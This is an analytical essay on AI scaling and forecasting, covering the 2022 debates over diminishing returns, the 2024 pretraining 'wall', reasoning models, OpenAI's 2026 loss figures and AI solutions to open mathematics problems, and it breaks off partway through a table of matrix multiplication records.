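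Models had grown about a thousandfold over the previous four years, and phdead wrote that this could not happen again. Chips no longer doubled in speed every two years. The largest training runs already cost around $10 million, which was close to the most that companies would spend on something that earned them no money, and nobody was yet willing to spend billions on one. Over the next few years, phdead expected many new uses for existing techniques and less growth in the most studied areas. In the comments, phdead predicted "a chilly fall", but not a full winter.

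Gwern restated the argument as a claim that an overhang was being used up. For years people had used far less computing power on neural networks than was available, and they could catch up only once. After that, progress would again depend on research ideas, which arrive unpredictably. phdead called the summary "spot on".

The commenter who replied most fully expected more money and talent to offset the increase in difficulty, so problems would have to become much harder for progress to slow significantly. The commenter added that deep learning had been popular for only about ten years, whereas particle physics had reached diminishing returns from larger colliders after decades of work. They also argued that methods improve in S-curves, with new ones taking over as old ones level off. Graphics processors had taken over when ordinary processors stopped improving quickly, and the techniques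 of a few years later probably already existed in immature form.

The argument that the field is young is the weakest of these. In the Jones model, research gets harder as a field advances, not as it ages, and a field whose compute grows tenfold a year can use up easy gains very quickly. The argument about money also had a gap. The same commenter thought it unlikely, though not inconceivable, that training budgets would rise further, but also described how they might. More useful models could bring in more revenue and so attract more investment, and because human labour is expensive, an artificial substitute could be worth a very costly training run.

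Another reply drew the opposite conclusion from phdead's evidence. It argued that if the successes since 2018 had needed hardly any new fundamental ideas, then a great deal was possible without them, and a single new idea might bring several more years of progress. Both sides accepted that most of the progress had come from compute. The central disagreement was probably over how many new ideas the field would need and how soon it would find them.

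CSET later gave the same warning, with cost figures, when it estimated how often AI-written programs would pass their tests. It found early signs that diminishing returns were weakening the push for larger models. The growth of compute in the largest training runs appeared to be slowing, and people who downloaded freely available models preferred medium-sized ones to larger, more powerful ones from the same developers. But CSET did not conclude that large investments had stopped making sense, because shrinking gains might still justify rising costs, and a small improvement could be enough to produce a valuable or dangerous ability.

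### How the forecasts turned out

Some of the forecasts had dates or numbers, so it is possible to check them.

| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 73 forecasters in 2021: the best MMLU score will be 57.1% in June 2022 and 63.4% in June 2023 | Chinchilla scored 67.6% in March 2022 |
| Researchers in 2021: AI will solve 12% of the problems in MATH, a mathematics test, in 2022 | 50% in 2022 and 90% by June 2024 |
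| Thompson and colleagues, 2020: on current trends, a 5% error rate on ImageNet is unaffordable | Scores levelled off short of 5% |
| phdead, 2022: models will not grow another thousandfold | True of every model whose size is public |
| phdead, 2022: less growth in the most studied areas | Wrong: language models improved enormously |
| Gwern, 2022: $10 million training runs will become ordinary | Right, and many runs cost far more |
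| Gwern, 2022: large companies will be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their models | Wrong after ChatGPT |

Forecasters expected much slower progress on MMLU and MATH than the field made. Hoffmann and colleagues reported the MMLU forecasts next to their own result, and Marginal Revolution's *AI trends relative to AI predictions* (2024) gives the figures for MATH. MATH tested reasoning, the ability that sceptics thought models would not gain by getting larger.

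Thompson and colleagues were partly right. Growth in compute fell from about tenfold a year to about threefold, as one would expect if tenfold growth was too expensive to sustain. But threefold growth is still very fast, and the field did not run into the limits they had expected "soon". The ImageNet result is also hard to interpret. Some of the test's labels are wrong, so a program can name an object correctly and still be marked wrong, and much of the field had moved on to other tests by the time scores flattened.

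The evidence on Marcus's examples was mixed from the beginning. DeepMind published the Chinchilla results in the same month as his essay. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, Chinchilla answered 43.6% of the questions correctly without being shown examples, against 29.5% for Gopher, a large gain on one of the abilities he had listed as faltering. But Chinchilla was no less toxic than Gopher, and it did slightly worse on college mathematics and formal logic, where neither model scored far above chance. The later jump on MATH shows that reasoning was not stuck, but the gains came from better training and prompting as well as larger models. In an interview with Communications of the ACM, Marcus later described the essay as an argument that scaling would not lead to artificial general intelligence. That claim is narrower than the title and has no date, so a few years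 of fast progress cannot refute it. The suggestion that returns were already failing in 2022 did not hold up.

phdead's statements about inputs have lasted better than the conclusion. PaLM, the Google model that was among the largest of 2022, had 540 billion parameters, so a thousandfold increase would mean 540 trillion. No company has announced anything close to that, though the leading ones no longer publish the sizes of their models. Gwern had also predicted that parameter counts would stop rising after PaLM, but for the opposite reason. Chinchilla had shown that developers could get better models by spending compute on more text, so a halt in size did not mean a halt in progress. A sceptic and an optimist made nearly the same forecast about size and disagreed completely about what would follow.

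Compute is the better measure of effort here. Growing 3.3-fold a year, it would rise about 200-fold between the spring of 2022 and late 2026. A thousandfold rise would take nearly six years, compared with four in phdead's earlier period, so growth slowed but did not stop. The remark about billion-dollar runs was true when phdead wrote it, and it included the word "yet". Whether any single run has since cost billions is hard to know, because companies rarely publish the figure. But by 2026 the largest technology companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year, mostly on data centres. A forecast that treated budgets of around $10 million as close to a ceiling missed this, the most important change.

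The post did foresee one problem, the disappointing results from larger pretraining runs that were reported in late 2024. By then developers had begun to rely on reasoning models, a new method of the kind that phdead had called the "X factor". One S-curve had flattened, at least for a while, and another had started in time. The commenter who had expected this pattern could not have known when it would happen.

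Even forecasters who assumed continued scaling underestimated its pace. In a 2020 report known as *Bio Anchors*, the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated that computing would become cheap enough for human-level AI around 2050. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published in February 2026, describes a check of the report's assumptions, which showed that Cotra had underestimated the yearly growth of *effective compute*. This measure combines spending, chip prices, the length of training runs and improvements in algorithms. A later model by the researcher Tom Davidson also underestimated this growth.

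Gwern called the forecast about public access the essay's most important mistake. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a somewhat improved version of an existing model with a more convenient web page, and its popularity surprised people inside and outside the company. Competitors dropped their caution and hurried to release their own products. ChatGPT's popularity also increased the effort going into AI, because companies could now point to paying customers when they asked for money. phdead had assumed that training runs would keep costing money without bringing any in, as they largely did in early 2022.

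## 2023 to 2026: pretraining stops improving, then starts again

ChatGPT's popularity gave AI companies the money to train much larger models, but for almost three years other changes improved their products more than size did. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and it led the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for about a year, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. The research group Epoch AI builds the ECI from many benchmarks to measure model ability on a single scale. Many developers and investors expected GPT-4's successor to beat it by as much as GPT-4 had beaten GPT-3. In late 2024 reporters learned that this was not happening.

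### The "wall" of November 2024

On 9 November 2024, The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, had improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Some employees doubted it was reliably better at tasks such as coding. Four days later, Bloomberg reported that a new version of Google's Gemini had fallen short of the company's hopes, and that Anthropic was having similar trouble with its largest Claude model. Developers had already used most of the good text they could easily get, and very large training runs were expensive, slow and prone to hardware failures.

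In 2024, Ilya Sutskever told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. He had co-founded OpenAI, championed scaling there and left earlier that year to start another company. In December he went further at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, saying that "Pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end." He argued that computing power keeps growing but there is only one internet, so the field is using up text like a fossil fuel.

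Sutskever did not conclude that AI would stall. He showed a chart of the brain and body sizes of mammals, in which most species lie along one line but humans and their extinct relatives lie along a steeper one. He took this as a sign that people might find another way to scale. A year later, on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, he called 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling and said that the field was back in an age of research, this time with big computers.

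Gary Marcus, who had warned of diminishing returns in 2022, said the reports had confirmed his view and expected the economics of the industry to disappoint investors. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted "there is no wall". Satya Nadella of Microsoft said a new scaling law was emerging, in which models give better answers by using more compute while they answer. There was already some evidence for this, because OpenAI had released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, that September.

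Outsiders could not settle the dispute because the companies kept their loss figures secret. The two sides were also partly talking about different things. The news reports were mostly about pretraining, while Altman's post would be true if any method kept improving the models.

### Two disappointing launches

OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated that its pretraining used roughly ten times as much compute as GPT-4's, and found everything a little better in ways that were hard to pin down. OpenAI's comparison with two other models was more informative. It included AIME, an American mathematics contest for secondary school students, and GPQA, a set of postgraduate-level science questions.

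| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | Price per million tokens of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, a general model | 9.3% | 53.6% | $10 |
| GPT-4.5, a much larger general model | 36.7% | 71.4% | $150 |
| o3-mini, a small reasoning model | 87.3% | 79.7% | $4.40 |

Scale had helped, since GPT-4.5 solved about four times as many contest problems as GPT-4o. But a small reasoning model solved more than twice as many as GPT-4.5, at about a thirtieth of the price per token. Reasoning models write much longer answers, so the gap in cost per answer was smaller. In April OpenAI announced that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from its service for software developers. On these numbers, the model's main problem was its high price for what it could do, though critics saw a failure of scaling.

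GPT-5 followed in August 2025. The software that chose between a fast model and a reasoning model for each question malfunctioned on the first day. Many users missed the friendlier GPT-4o, and Altman brought it back within days. Marcus called GPT-5 "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming". In a headline, The New Yorker asked what would happen if AI did not get much better than it already was.

GPT-5 was a poor test of whether larger pretraining runs still improve models, because its pretraining run probably wasn't larger. Epoch AI's staff estimated that OpenAI had trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5, because work done after pretraining was improving models faster. They expected OpenAI to return to larger runs for GPT-6.

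Frequent releases had also made each step look smaller. GPT-4 came nearly three years after GPT-3, so most people saw the whole gain at once, but GPT-5 came four months after the reasoning model o3. The Decoder reports that the lead on ECI changed 17 times after February 2024 and that the median model stayed on top for about seven weeks. Epoch AI estimates that the index has risen 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, which is about two points every seven weeks. Few users would notice a two-point gain, though seven of them add up to a year's progress.

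### What OpenAI's loss figures show

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the figures that outsiders had lacked. They give the loss of 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of code from OpenAI's own codebase that the models had not trained on. The table shows some of these models, and its last column converts loss to perplexity, assuming natural logarithms.

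| Model | Release | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | late 2022 | 0.99 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 0.913 | 2.49 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 2.47 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 2.40 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | 0.871 | 2.39 |
| GPT-6.2 | November 2026 | 0.761 | 2.14 |
| Unreleased model | none | 0.732 | 2.08 |

The loss fell by about 0.04 in the 35 months after GPT-4, or about 0.014 a year. It then fell by 0.11 in nine months, or 0.147 a year, about ten times as fast. The ratio depends on the starting point. Counting from GPT-3.5, the earlier pace was about 0.037 a year, and the later pace was only four times as fast. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the series for METR, leaving out the unreleased model. They got 0.022 a year until February 2026 and 0.156 a year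 after that, or 7.1 times as fast.

GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4 by less than the published scaling laws predict. The exponent that Kaplan and colleagues measured in 2020 implies that ten times the compute lowers the loss by 11%, but GPT-4.5's loss was only 4% below GPT-4's. DeepMind's formula includes a floor that the loss can't go below, and ten times the compute removes about 30% of the loss above it. The floor must be below 0.732, the loss of OpenAI's best model, so GPT-4 was at least 0.18 above it. GPT-4.5 should therefore have lowered the loss by at least 0.054, but it lowered it by 0.037. This comparison is rough, because both laws describe other kinds of text and the factor of ten is Karpathy's estimate, but it agrees with what the reporters had heard in 2024.

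The sceptics were therefore largely right about pretraining at OpenAI. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a blog post on the figures, Zvi Mowshowitz sees little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. He concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress over that period came almost entirely from work done after pretraining.

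### How ability rose while loss stood still

Reasoning models improve through a fairly simple loop:

1. Developers give the model a large number of problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics questions or coding tasks with tests.
2. The model writes several long attempts at each problem.
3. The program checks the results.
4. Training makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed ones less likely.

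Over many rounds of training, models learn to break a problem into parts, check their work and try another approach when they get stuck. OpenAI's loss figures don't reflect this learning, because they measure how well the *base model*, the model after pretraining alone, predicts the next token. Pachocki lists this as one of the measure's weaknesses.

The Chinese company DeepSeek published a clear example in January 2025. It took a finished base model and trained it further using only reinforcement learning, without showing it worked solutions written by people. The model's score on AIME rose from 15.6% to 71%. The pretraining did not change, so the whole gain came from reinforcement learning.

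Figures from inside the leading laboratories show the same effect. Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied to Pachocki in December with Anthropic's own loss curve. Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, was the first author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws. He compared loss with AECI, Anthropic's internal version of Epoch's index, and IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, an article on a Chinese technology news site, gives his numbers for four OpenAI models:

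| Model | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

Moving from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 lowered the loss by 0.028 and added 10 points to the index. Moving from GPT-4o to o3 lowered it by only 0.002 but added 22 points, so OpenAI made the larger gain with almost no improvement in pretraining. Three of Anthropic's models also had almost identical losses, but their scores rose from 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 133 for Claude 3.6 Sonnet and 140 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

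These scores are less exact than they look. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) notes that the evaluators ran the models in different configurations. According to *Epoch AI*, a reference page on the group, Anthropic's version draws on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and is not directly comparable with the public index. The gap between o1 and o3 is smaller on Epoch AI's public index, where they score about 143 and 147. Neither difference is nearly large enough to cancel the gain over GPT-4o.

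Both indices rely on *item response theory*, a method that exam designers use to compare people who sat different tests. It gives every model an ability and every test a difficulty, and assumes that a model's chance of success follows an S-shaped curve as its ability rises relative to the test's difficulty. Overlap in the tests that models took lets the method place them all on one scale. It also deals with much of the ceiling problem, because on such a curve, going from 98% to 99% correct takes about as much added ability as going from 50% to 67%.

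Epoch AI found that the best score on the public index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, and dated the change to April 2024. METR's *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time, also began growing about 40% faster around October 2024. A separate Epoch AI analysis found that since the first reasoning models appeared that September, the best scores have risen by 14 points a year, against 6 for models that do not reason. The estimated change in April came five months before the preview of o1, which counts against the view that reasoning models caused it. But the estimate could be off by some months because it relies on a handful of record scores, and GPT-4's unusually long lead flattened the period just before.

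Several things changed at about the same time. Epoch AI lists heavier use of reinforcement learning, more compute for each answer, and long written reasoning. Progress did not speed up on one of the four measures it examined, which came from WeirdML V2, a set of machine-learning tasks in which a model has five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at such conditions. If so, the second route improves models mainly on the kinds of work that developers train them for, and gains on one measure are weaker evidence of gains elsewhere.

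The speed-up also came at different times for different companies. In late 2026, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist separated the scores by developer in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024. Anthropic's did so only in late 2025, a change that METR notes in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Each company sped up once, and the field as a whole did not speed up twice. Nostalgebraist suspects that large-scale reinforcement learning reached Anthropic later, which would mean that each company got one lasting increase in pace when it adopted the method.

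### A faulty inference from MMLU

While ability was improving faster on these measures, progress on the older exam MMLU seemed to be slowing. A 2025 paper compared the shrinking yearly gains on MMLU with the industry's rising spending and concluded that returns were diminishing. Scores given by the newsletter Understanding AI appear to support this. GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, GPT-4o 88.7% in 2024 and GPT-4.1 90.2% in 2025, so the yearly gain fell from 2.3 points to 1.5 while spending grew enormously.

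MMLU scores were nearing their limit. About 6.5% of the benchmark's questions contain errors, so Understanding AI puts the highest legitimate score at about 93%. Progress looks different if we measure how far each model was from that limit.

| Model | Score | Gain in points | Distance from 93% | Share of the distance closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 86.4% | | 6.6 | |
| GPT-4o | 88.7% | 2.3 | 4.3 | 35% |
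| GPT-4.1 | 90.2% | 1.5 | 2.8 | 35% |

By this measure the pace did not change. The exact match is partly luck, because nobody knows the limit precisely. With a limit of 95%, the shares are 27% and 24%. But steady progress near a ceiling always produces smaller and smaller gains in points, however much the developer spends.

Extending the earlier trend would have been just as misleading, because it would have overestimated progress. MMLU scores rose about 14 points a year, from GPT-3's 43.9% in 2020 to GPT-4's 86.4% in 2023. At that rate, the best model would have scored more than 100% by 2024.

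The comparison also divides the gain in MMLU score by total spending, which treats money spent on anything else as wasted. The industry spent its money on data centres, on running models for hundreds of millions of users, and on reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, which a general-knowledge exam like MMLU hardly tests. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were also cheaper to use than GPT-4. OpenAI charged developers $30 per million input tokens for GPT-4 at its launch and $2 for GPT-4.1, which scored higher.

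Measuring diminishing returns requires holding the method fixed, varying the effort and using a measure with plenty of room left for improvement. Kaplan and colleagues did this in 2020, and their curves show steeply diminishing returns. The 2025 paper's conclusion about scaling was therefore true, but its evidence could not support it.

### Ord's argument that the new route is expensive

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord accepted that reasoning models had improved quickly and asked how long that could last. In his October 2025 essay *How Well Does RL Scale?*, he compared two charts that OpenAI had published with o1. One plotted accuracy on AIME against the compute used for reinforcement learning, and the other against the compute used for answering. Accuracy rose steadily in both as compute multiplied, but about half as steeply for reinforcement learning. A gain that takes 100 times more compute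 for answering therefore takes about 10,000 times more for reinforcement learning.

Ord then linked this to pretraining. Earlier research had suggested that using 1,000 times more compute for answering improves a model about as much as using 100 times more for pretraining, which is roughly the step from one numbered GPT model to the next. By doubling the number of zeros in 1,000, Ord estimated that the same step would take about a million times more compute with reinforcement learning alone.

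Developers could easily make the first increases in reinforcement learning compute because they started from almost nothing. If pretraining takes 100 units of compute and reinforcement learning takes 1, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises the total from 101 to 110, or about 9%. Once reinforcement learning also takes 100 units, the next tenfold increase raises the total from 200 to 1,100. In July 2025, xAI said it had used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining in its model Grok 4. Ord concluded that developers would soon be unable to keep scaling up reinforcement learning without greatly increasing total compute.

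Longer reasoning makes every answer more expensive. In December 2024 an early version of o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles on which earlier models had scored poorly. With 172 times as much compute it scored 87.5%. That roughly halved the failures, but even a rich company would hesitate to pay so much for most tasks.

This argument is strong only if the method stays fixed. In December 2025, the foundation that runs ARC-AGI tested GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored 90.5% at about $12 a puzzle. The foundation put the cost of the expensive o3 run at about $4,500 a puzzle, so the cost fell almost 400-fold in a year. Ord's curves describe what happens when a developer uses more compute with one method, and they reveal little about how quickly developers improve the method.

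Redwood Research, an AI safety group, replied to concerns of this kind in *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling*. One reader proposed checking on METR's tasks whether the cost of running the models doubles faster than the length of the tasks they can do. Suppose a model completes a one-hour task for $5, when a person would charge $100. If it later completes an eight-hour task for $40, its cost is still 5% of the person's, and progress on these terms can continue. If the eight-hour task costs $400, the model's cost has risen to 50% of the person's, and after one more such step it would be five times as much. This check can show whether anyone will have a financial reason to use the models at full strength, but not whether the models will keep getting better.

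By nostalgebraist's reading of the index, ability has kept rising since Ord's essay at about the pace that reasoning models set in 2024. If reinforcement learning were the only source of gains and its cost had risen as Ord calculated, a slowdown would probably have begun to show by late 2026. But other sources were available by then, including pretraining.

### Why pretraining improved again in 2026

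Pachocki attributes the steep fall in loss mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to AI automating the work. He adds that AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models.

The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, gives a more specific explanation with the same main cause. In this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. By then, OpenAI had far more compute than its models were using, so it could scale up several times in quick succession once it had solved the technical problems. Outside estimates put the largest training runs at three to four months, which gw thinks fits a gap of five to six months between Spud and GPT-6.2. gw offers this as the default explanation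 until someone finds a better one, not as established fact.

The dates fit only approximately. In April 2026, *A week of new models*, in the newsletter AI Central, described GPT-5.5 as the first model OpenAI had pretrained from scratch since GPT-4.5, and said every version in between was built on one older base. But thezvi sees loss improving from GPT-5.3, some weeks earlier, which should not happen if GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.2 shared the same unchanged base. OpenAI may have continued pretraining the old base on more text, or the newsletter may have been wrong.

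According to the 2020 scaling law, lowering the loss from 0.913 to 0.871 with a fixed method would take about 2.6 times as much compute, and lowering it from 0.871 to 0.761 would take about 15 times as much. By this rough measure, OpenAI's improvement over nine months was equivalent to a 15-fold increase in compute, though nobody outside the company can tell how much of it came from more compute and how much from better methods.

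At Anthropic, better methods seem to have mattered more than most outsiders assumed. Kaplan said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, some with far fewer. Some of these models set new records. For comparison, 10^26 operations is about 160 times the compute used to train Gopher, DeepMind's 2021 model. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who also co-wrote the 2020 paper, said that much of the recent gain in ability had come from improved algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. He still considers compute an important foundation for research. Developers need a great deal of it for the experiments that find better algorithms, so a model with a modest final training run can still take a lot of compute to develop.

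If gw is right, the speed-up was largely a one-time release of stored progress, and extrapolating it for years would repeat the mistake of those who extrapolated the flat line in 2025. Alternatively, AI may have begun to speed up pretraining research and may continue to do so. Pachocki considers a sudden wave of such advances conceivable as early as 2027, by analogy with mathematics, where OpenAI's models began to solve open problems once the loss reached about 0.76. Thezvi objects that the lower loss may not have caused the mathematical results, since everything else about the models was improving too.

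### How far to trust the loss figures

Radar Digital reports that METR puts the speed-up in loss at four to ten times, but that measures of capability showed no equivalent speed-up. Researchers disagree about why. Pachocki's figures may exaggerate the change in the models, or the available benchmarks may miss some of it.

Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Thezvi doubts this but accepts it is possible, because OpenAI has acknowledged that the sample of held-out code is small. The sample also comes from a single company. A model trained on a larger share of code would predict OpenAI's code better without necessarily knowing more about anything else. Pachocki concedes that the test is a poor guide to the general ability of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of what they trained on. He published it because OpenAI relies on these numbers to judge its progress.

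With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft tested its own base model, MAI-2, on the same code, split into tokens the same way, and got a loss of 0.819, close to GPT-5.6 Sol's. This makes it less likely that the low losses come from some peculiarity of OpenAI's training data, but a single model cannot confirm the shape of the curve.

The *tokenizer*, the program that splits text into tokens, is a more technical source of error. Suppose a file splits into 1,000 tokens and the model's average loss per token is 0.90, for a total of 900. A tokenizer with longer tokens might split the same file into 950. An equally good model would still have a total loss of 900, but its average would be 0.947. The 0.047 difference is larger than the whole improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5.3 Codex.

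OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi reports a concern that the published curve does not correct for this. The newer tokenizer has about twice as many tokens in its vocabulary, so it tends to split text into fewer pieces. If OpenAI made no correction, its models improved somewhat more in 2023 and 2024 than the curve shows. The change came too early to explain the fall in 2026. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggests reporting bits per byte, which divides the total number of bits by the size of the file and so does not depend on the tokenizer.

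Most companies are even harder to compare with each other. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report on Kaplan's post, each company measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare only the slopes of the curves. Anthropic's loss has also fallen.

Nobody knows the floor either, and estimates of progress depend on it. If the floor is 0.5, OpenAI removed 10% of the avoidable loss in the 35 months after GPT-4 and 30% of the remainder in the next nine months. If it is 0.7, the shares are 20% and 64%. Progress sped up sharply in both cases, but a floor of 0.7 would leave little more to gain from pretraining.

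Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, a perplexity of almost exactly 2. He does not know what those abilities will be, and says that nobody could have predicted which ones would appear at the earlier levels. The date is also uncertain, because OpenAI would take about five months to get from GPT-6.2's loss of 0.761 to 0.70 at the pace of 2026, but more than four years at the pace of the three years before.

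## 2025 to 2026: old mathematics problems are solved while other hard fields lag

Mathematics looked like good evidence for a stall until OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in 2026. Its open problems are hard by definition, because people have tried and failed to solve them, and human progress on them had always been slow.

AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* gives a rough idea of how slowly people settle notable conjectures, which are statements that mathematicians suspect are true but have not proved. In 2014 the group collected the ones it could find on Wikipedia, and in 2020 it checked which ones people had since settled. The group estimates that half of such conjectures stay open for more than about 100 years. At that rate, people would solve about two problems from a list of 100 famous open ones every three years. The group warns that biases probably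 distort the estimate. For example, a conjecture that somebody proves within a week rarely becomes famous.

### From contest questions to the Riemann hypothesis

In early 2026 Epoch AI's researchers asked the mathematician Daniel Litt to name the hardest problem that AI could solve. In the interview, *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, Litt suggested the International Mathematical Olympiad as a baseline, a contest for secondary school students in which practically every leading model had earned a gold-medal score.

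Epoch AI also runs a much harder test, FrontierMath, whose questions have definite answers that a program can check. When its hardest section, Tier 4, opened in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the research-level questions. In September 2026, according to the Chinese news site QbitAI, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. The failure rate fell about 40-fold in fourteen months.

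The people who wrote the Tier 4 questions already knew the answers. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* also has a separate collection of problems that nobody had solved when Epoch AI listed them, but whose solutions a program could check. One is to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a grid of 668 rows and 668 columns filled with 1s and −1s, in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. A computer can check a proposed grid by comparing about 223,000 pairs of rows. In August 2026 a commenter on the newsletter Understanding AI counted 3 of the 50 problems as solved, mostly the less interesting ones.

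By then older problems were being solved. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math* reports that the 153-year-old Maxwell conjecture was disproved on 30 July. In September OpenAI's model took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems.

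One of the October papers dealt with the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in mathematics. The zeros of the zeta function (the inputs for which it equals zero) determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that every nontrivial zero has a real part of exactly 1/2. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) explains that mathematicians had excluded zeros only from a narrowing sliver at the edge of the possible region. OpenAI's model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8. Six weeks later, on 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the whole hypothesis.

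A week before, forecasters still expected a proof in 2035, according to thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Noahpinion's *AI biosecurity* reports that Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, guessed in an October interview that AI would need until 2050. Both dates were reasonable, given how slowly people had progressed over the previous 150 years.

Until then, sceptics could reasonably ask whether AI was solving only the famous problems that happened to be easy for it. The Riemann hypothesis is a much better test, because people had said decades in advance that only a very capable AI would solve it.

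### How many problems AI has solved

The share of problems that AI has solved depends heavily on which list people use. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) ranks problems by importance, as judged by AI models that compared them in pairs. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), a LessWrong post, ranks problems by how often papers mention them.

| Problems considered | Solved | Share |
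|---|---|---|
| 50 on Epoch AI's list | 3 by August 2026 | 6% |
| About 4,000 that OpenAI gave its model | about 234 in the October release, plus partial results on others | 6% |
| 500 ranked by ProofAtlas | 90 in the October release | 18% |
| 100 ranked by djbinder | 32 in six months | 32% |

djbinder counted 32 solutions, more than people had found for such problems from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a single year was four. At the 100-year half-life, there would be about one solution every year and a half, so the recent pace was roughly 90 times as fast.

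Counterexamples were a minority of the AI results in two counts, though one might expect AI to find mostly these, since a single case can disprove a general statement and a computer can search through many cases. Among djbinder's top 300 problems, they made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade. Leech and colleagues put the share in OpenAI's October release at 21%.

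djbinder's list leaves several things out. How often papers mention a problem measures its fame, which only partly reflects its difficulty or importance, and a problem without a well-known name is hard to count at all. The timing of the papers matters too, because a solved problem attracts new ones. A count of solved problems also leaves out failed attempts. OpenAI's model got no result on about nine in ten of the problems it tried, and OpenAI has not published a list of them.

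AI solved a larger share of the most famous problems, perhaps because the lists cover different amounts of effort. OpenAI gave most of its 4,000 problems one prompt and about three hours of computing for each solution. djbinder counted everything that anyone achieved in six months, including long runs aimed at a single famous problem.

A fixed list also runs out. If AI solved 32% of the remaining problems every six months, it would solve 32 on djbinder's list, then 22, then 15. The count would halve within a year even though AI had become no worse, and an observer might mistake this for a slowdown. Tao (2026) thinks people are now mining good problems like a non-renewable resource. Anyone can invent endless questions, such as the value of some distant digit of pi, but few of them teach anybody much.

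### A plateau and a limit in matrix multiplication

A *matrix* is a grid of numbers, and multiplying matrices takes up much of the world's computing, including most of the work of training AI. To multiply two *n*-by-*n* matrices, the school method uses *n* multiplications for each of the *n*² cells in the answer, or *n*³ in total. Mathematicians want to find the *exponent* of matrix multiplication, which is the smallest power of *n* that is enough when *n* is very large, ignoring constant factors and allowing for an arbitrarily small excess. It cannot be less than 2, because the answer has *n*² cells.

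In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. The method also works when the four entries are themselves matrices, so it can be repeated on smaller and smaller blocks. Matrices with 1,024 rows and columns can be halved ten times. According to Xataka's *Hemos pasado 57 años buscando el 'santo grial' de las multiplicaciones*, the school method then takes 8^10 multiplications, about 1.07 billion, while Strassen's takes 7^10, about 282 million. The number of multiplications in Strassen's method grows as the number of rows raised to the power log₂ 7, about 2.807.

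The table shows most of the later records listed in *A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization* (Zadeh, 2026). The last row is OpenAI's.

| Year | Exponent at most | Gain on the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1969 | 3 | |
| 1969 | 2.8074 | 0.193 |
| 1978 | 2.796 | 0.011 |
| 1979 | 2.7799 | 0.016 |
| 1981 | 2.522 | 0.258 |
| 1982 | 2.4955 | 0.026 |
| 1986 | 2.479 | 0.017 |
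| 1990 | 2.375477 | 0.104 |
| 2010 | 2.37369 | 0.0018 |
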